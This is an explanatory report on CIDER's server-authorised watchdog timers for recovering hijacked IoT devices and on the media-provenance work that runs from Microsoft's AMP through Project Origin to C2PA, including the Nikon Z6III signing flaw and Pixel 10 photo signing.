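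Their system, CIDER, adapts an old part called a watchdog timer, which restarts a machine that has frozen. Working software has to reset the timer regularly, and if it stops, the timer restarts the machine. Malware can reset an ordinary timer just as well, so Xu and colleagues designed one that needs the server's permission:

1. After each restart, protected start-up code sets the timer, for example to one day, and gives it the server's public key.
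2. The firmware gets a random number from the timer and sends it to the server with a DICE attestation.
3. If the server approves, it signs a ticket with that random number and the extra time allowed.
4. The timer checks the signature and the number, then adds the time. An old ticket has the wrong number and fails.

Suppose attackers take over a city's air-quality sensors. The administrator notices, prepares a patch and sets the server to stop approving the old firmware. Within a day the sensors' timers run out and restart them. The start-up code runs before the attackers' software can, and it no longer has permission to start the old firmware. It
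 runs a small recovery program that downloads the patch, then installs the patch after another restart.

Uncompromised firmware can fetch a "boot ticket" in advance so that the device doesn't need a network connection at every start. But a hijacker who already holds a ticket can use it to survive one more restart. Somebody also has to notice the attack, because until then the server will probably keep signing tickets.

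Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on three boards. These are the start-up times in seconds:

| Board and approximate price | Without CIDER | With a boot ticket | Without a boot ticket | With a small patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge, $240 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 6.42 | 15.6 |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, $35 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 8.61 | 20.8 |
| Nucleo-L476RG, $15 | 0.01 | 4.35 | 17.5 | 30.2 |

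Once a device was running, its programs ran only 0.28% to 0.64% slower, even when the firmware fetched a ticket every minute. But startup on the cheapest board went from almost instant to more than four seconds, mainly because of the cryptography. That board is the closest to the devices that most need such a scheme. The delay hardly matters for a sensor that runs for months, but it would be a nuisance in a device that restarts often.

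No microcontroller had a timer of this kind in 2019, so the team built one from a separate chip that cost less than $3 in bulk. They thought other parts could bring the cost below $1. The Raspberry Pi also needed a soldered wire and, because it had no suitable latch, a TPM 2.0 chip that cost $2.09.

The paper promised "unconditional" recovery. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) disputed this in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*. Lazarus is a later system that runs the timer in TrustZone instead of on a separate chip. The two researchers found that attackers could easily put devices out of action by tampering with the tickets. Exploiting a weakness in the trusted firmware could also block recovery altogether.

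The second finding is more serious, but it depends on a bug in code that Xu and colleagues explicitly assumed was bug-free. The first follows from the basic idea, since if a device stops when it doesn't receive permission to keep running, an attacker has a reason to block that permission. Xu and colleagues had assumed that nobody could block the network for long. They also suggested a "safe mode" that would keep devices such as lifts moving with the network connection off.

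Al Atiiq and Gehrmann built a similar system that checks whether a network fault or an attack caused the interruption, and can keep a minimal program running in the meantime. In their tests under network attack, devices with Lazarus were available 1.66% of the time and devices with the new design 99.95%. The second figure counts time in the minimal program as available, so it overstates how much useful work a device would do. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann kept the timer and the tickets, and thought a similar fix would work with CIDER's separate chip.

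## Signed manifests for media: AMP, Project Origin and C2PA

England moved into media work at the request of a colleague, Eric Horvitz, who is now Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In Microsoft's *What can we do?* (2021), Horvitz recalls watching several deepfakes of political leaders at Davos in early 2019 with the director of a major news organisation, who asked him what could be done. Horvitz sketched an answer that combined watermarks, strong security and a record of permitted changes. Later that year he recruited England for security, Henrique Malvar for signal processing, and Cédric Fournet and Manuel Costa for their work on shared ledgers.

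Horvitz wanted a "glass-to-glass" system, in which the pixels on a viewer's screen properly represent the light that reached the camera. The group spent hours at a whiteboard proposing designs and attacking them. This explains why Horvitz wanted England, but no source found gives England's own motive for the move. England explains the resulting system in a recorded talk listed on Microsoft's *Project Origin* page.

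### Certifying real media

The group described its system in January 2020 in *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), which has 19 authors. They thought software for detecting fakes might help in the short term but was "destined to fail", because fakes would soon be too good for people or algorithms to recognise reliably. A forger can also test a fake against a detector and change it until it passes.

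They proposed that publishers sign their genuine media instead. But a single signature on a video file doesn't work well. Video services re-encode files to suit different screens and connections, which changes the hash. Players also start playback after a few seconds, before they have the whole file to check.

### One news video in AMP

Suppose a broadcaster publishes a ten-minute report. It makes copies at several quality levels and adds a watermark to each. The watermark has to be added before hashing because it changes the file. AMP's tools then cut each copy into chunks of, say, ten seconds and hash every chunk. The hashes go into a manifest with the title and the publisher's name.

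The list of hashes for a long video can itself be slow to download. AMP can therefore arrange them in a **Merkle tree**, which combines hashes in pairs until few are left. Take four chunks with the hashes 17, 64, 52 and 38, and the toy function H from the earlier examples, which divides by 83 and keeps the remainder:

- H(1764) = 21
- H(5238) = 09
- H(2109) = 34

The manifest only needs to contain 34. The first chunk arrives with 64 and 09 attached, so the player can hash the chunk to get 17, then work up through 21 to 34. If somebody has altered the chunk and its hash is now 18, the player gets 38 and then 74 instead of 34, so the check fails before the second chunk arrives.

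The broadcaster signs the manifest and sends its hash, with a copyright notice, to a ledger that media organisations run jointly. The notice is meant to give publishers a legal means of acting against false manifests. Ledger entries are permanent, so a publisher can withdraw a manifest only by adding a new entry that cancels it. The ledger's software runs in secure enclaves, which protect it even from the company that owns the servers. The ledger returns a signed receipt that anyone can check without contacting it again.

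Finally, the broadcaster uploads the manifest to a database and releases the video. When somebody plays it:

1. The browser hashes the chunks as they arrive.
2. It uses the hashes to find the manifest and receipt in the database.
3. It checks the broadcaster's signature and the ledger's receipt.
4. If everything matches, it shows a green tick. If it finds no valid manifest, it looks for the watermark.

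England and colleagues built a browser extension that did this for YouTube videos whose manifests were in the database. The extension had to download each video a second time because the player did not fetch the data in the same fixed chunks. They hoped that manifests would eventually travel inside the media files, which would make the database unnecessary.

The watermark is a faint pattern of noise that contains an identifier for the video, the publisher's web address and a signature over both. If a website re-encodes the video and loses the manifest, software can read the watermark and request the original record from the publisher. The watermark is meant to survive ordinary compression but not heavy editing, such as replacing a face.

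AMP's watermark has no secret key to leak, unlike the copy-control watermarks that the darknet paper criticised. A pirate gains nothing by removing it, since the video plays with or without it. But the signature covers only the identifier and the address, so a forger who copied the whole mark could make a fake video point to a real report. Someone would then have to compare the fake with the original video to detect the forgery.

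England, Malvar and colleagues said in the 2021 conference version of the paper that they had built the watermark only for audio.

### The ledger test and the index estimate

England and colleagues expected up to a billion new ledger entries a day, or about 11,575 a second. In one region of Microsoft's cloud, the ledger handled 34,316 entries a second on one computer, with an average delay of 105 milliseconds, and 30,013 on seven, with an average delay of 164 milliseconds. For the 2021 version, they built the same application on Hyperledger Fabric, a rival ledger, which handled 1,726 a second.

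Their estimate for the database is less reliable. They assumed 10,000 publishers, each releasing 100 ten-minute videos a day, with 60 chunks per video and 99 re-encoded copies of each. An index entry takes 64 bytes, which gives these totals for one year:

| What the index covers | Chunks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 22 billion | 1.4 terabytes |
| Originals and all copies | 2.2 trillion | about 140 terabytes |

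The paper gives 1.4 terabytes as the size for "all known chunks" and concludes that a single machine could hold the index, but this is true only of the originals. The 2021 version repeats the figure and adds another error, giving 3.65 billion videos a year where the same assumptions produce 36.5 billion. The design still works because hashes are spread evenly and an operator can easily divide the index among many machines, as the paper points out. But the database would cost far more than estimated.

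### Why its designers said AMP was not DRM

England and his colleagues wrote that AMP verifies who produced a video and does not verify, track or authorise the person who watches it. They denied that it was another attempt at copy protection, which readers might have suspected because England had helped to patent DRM and AMP also used hashes, signatures and enclaves.

I think the distinction between AMP and DRM is sound. Unlike a film seller who uses DRM, a publisher who uses AMP has no key to withhold, and the video plays even if every check fails. The 19 authors admitted that somebody could adapt AMP for DRM, but said that receipts anyone can verify would work against this and that they did not intend to change those receipts. Viewers give up some privacy in the version with a database, since whoever runs the database could see which videos people look up, but a manifest inside the file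 avoids that.

### From AMP to C2PA

The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were working on the same problem in a joint project, and The New York Times had a separate one. *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*, by Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues, describes how the three organisations met Microsoft's team through Partnership on AI events, notably one in London in May 2019. The four organisations formed Project Origin and used AMP as its technical base.

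Among the partners, the BBC had a browser extension that recognised a programme by its sound. Researchers at The New York Times had found that familiar details, such as a picture's date and place, built readers' trust more than technical descriptions did. Project Origin covered only the route from publisher to viewer, and the publisher vouched for everything before that. A separate group led by Adobe, the Content Authenticity Initiative, was recording a picture's history from the camera through the editing software.

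In February 2021, Microsoft, the BBC, Adobe, Arm, Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA to turn both efforts into one standard. C2PA presented version 1.0 in January 2022 at an event that Horvitz opened, according to Truepic. A C2PA manifest is normally embedded in the media file, as AMP's designers had hoped. Software can validate it using the signature, a trust list and the hashes, without a ledger receipt.

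England's contribution is clear in the early work but harder to trace later. Horvitz names him among the first four recruits, and he is first author of the AMP paper, though the paper does not specify who designed which part. The Project Origin paper lists its 25 authors alphabetically, so his position does not indicate how much he contributed. Two Microsoft patents from 2024 and 2025 show that he worked on media provenance after AMP. For the C2PA standard, the best evidence concerns a colleague, who says on Microsoft's *Kevin Kane* page that he wrote some sections and reviewed others. No similar statement about England has turned up. The evidence supports calling England a principal designer of a system that C2PA drew on, but not an author of the standard.

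### What a checker can be sure of

England returned to the subject as sixth author of the 2026 study by Young and colleagues. They began with a favourable case, in which a company generates a picture with AI and signs it in its own secure data centre. The company also adds a watermark and stores a soft hash, both of which point to a saved copy of the manifest. They then worked through what a checker might find after various attacks and errors.

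It lists 60 combinations of results. Only 20 justify high confidence, and they come down to two paths:

1. The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches the file.
2. The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a saved manifest whose hash matches the file.

Both paths require an exact match. If a social network removes the manifest but doesn't change the picture, the watermark can restore full confidence. If the network also compresses the picture, the watermark may survive but the hash will not match. AMP's designers had wanted the watermark for this situation, but in 2026 Young and colleagues treated a watermark without a matching hash as a low-confidence result that checking tools should generally not show the public. The caution is reasonable, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning, but it leaves much ordinary, honest media without a useful result.

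Even an accurate manifest can mislead. In one "reversal" attack, someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a genuine news photograph, and the tool records that AI modified the picture. A website then reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated", which discredits a real event. Young and colleagues suggest showing the original picture and marking the edited area so that viewers can judge the change.

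The attack also works in reverse. A forger removes the manifest and watermark from an AI picture, then signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. The picture will pass verification until somebody discovers the theft and the checker's trust list is updated.

The study is more favorable to detectors than the AMP paper was. It calls them a last resort for media that has evaded signing, watermarking and fingerprinting, but "the main line of defense" against people who misuse open-source generators, which need not sign anything. It gives a speculative estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are right about 95% of the time when they know the generator and nobody is trying to fool them, which would still mean 50,000 mistakes in a million files. Under attack, some detectors catch fewer than 30% of deepfakes. The study also warns that people will trust a good detector more, so its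 remaining mistakes will do more damage. The study's position is a partial retreat from "destined to fail", a judgment England had put his name to six years earlier.

### Signing on PCs, phones and cameras

Signing works well in a data centre because the administrators want it to work. On a PC, the administrator is usually the owner, who can replace or alter any program, including the one that writes manifests. A TPM can stop the owner from copying the signing key to another machine, but it does little to stop the wrong program on the same machine from using the key. That program can sign an AI picture as a photograph, and the signature will be valid.

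Young and colleagues therefore conclude that a valid manifest from such a machine proves that the file has not changed since signing, but not that the manifest was true when it was signed. To give a stronger guarantee, software companies would have to rebuild most applications so that the sensitive parts run in enclaves. They might also have to protect the connection from the camera or microphone and prevent users from adding their own statements. An ordinary offline camera has the same weakness unless its maker builds in an enclave.

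Phones are easier because Android and iOS can detect whether an owner has removed the system's restrictions, and they isolate applications from one another and from the owner. They also offer a form of attestation that can cover the signing program.

A test of this analysis came on 27 August 2025, when Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way to make the camera sign an unauthenticated picture. The camera can combine several exposures and lets the user choose an existing raw file as the first. According to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*, it did not check whether that file was authentic.

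Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, Digital Camera World reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

Nikon's own firmware signed the wrong input with Nikon's key, so Horshack did not need to steal a key or run an unauthorised program. A secure enclave would not have prevented this unless the code inside it also checked where the picture came from. The case supports the study's warning about inputs and suggests that the enclaves it calls for in cameras are necessary but not enough.

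Google's Pixel 10 is the more encouraging example. Google says the phone uses a separate security chip to sign every photograph taken with its camera app, and that the app has reached Assurance Level 2, the highest C2PA then defined. The phone can also add a trusted time to a picture while offline, so the signature remains useful after the certificate expires. This fits the study's view that phones are the easier case. But a phone that signs every photograph will also sign a photograph of a deepfake on a screen, because the glass-to-glass approach begins at the lens and cannot verify what was in front of it.

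### Objections and adoption

The most common complaint about C2PA is that manifests are easy to lose. A screenshot removes the manifest, and some social networks strip manifests from uploads. Watermarks and saved manifests help, within the limits described above. The law may help more. California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, will require large platforms to preserve provenance data from January 2027 where technically feasible. The act also calls for marks on AI media that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which current technology cannot provide, according to the study.

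Even when a manifest survives, viewers may not see it in a useful form. Platforms display manifests in very different ways, and the study found no settled guidance on how to show that one signature comes from a secure phone and another from an easily altered PC. It recommends that C2PA base common rules on research with users, which is sensible, but C2PA had by then existed for almost five years without such rules.

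Privacy is a harder problem, because a record of who took a picture can endanger that person. Aythora and colleagues wanted a recognised organisation to be able to vouch for a source without naming it. Google designed the Pixel's certificates so that nobody can use them to link pictures to each other or to the person who took them. These measures protect people who have the right equipment or a publisher's support.

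Someone who films an atrocity on an old phone may have neither. The human-rights group WITNESS has warned of a "digital divide" between media with provenance and media without it. AMP's designers and Project Origin replied that unsigned media should get a neutral signal, with no suggestion of distrust. But England and colleagues also wrote that once most media was signed, it would be prudent to tell viewers when a signature was missing, so this reply becomes weaker as more media is signed with C2PA.

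Critics also point out that a signed report can be false. Supporters agree, and Project Origin's partners explicitly declined to judge the truth of what publishers signed.

Companies have continued to join despite these problems. Horvitz (2024), in *Together*, reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google announced their support in February 2024, when C2PA had nearly 100 member companies. C2PA began certifying products in 2025. In May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a service for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks the history of pictures from two of its cameras. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that the focus is starting to shift from products supporting the standard to people relying on it, though the initiative exists to promote the standard.

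No figure was found for the share of published pictures that had a manifest in late 2026. In January, Young and colleagues expected checks of most files to find no manifest, watermark or matching fingerprint until C2PA became more common.
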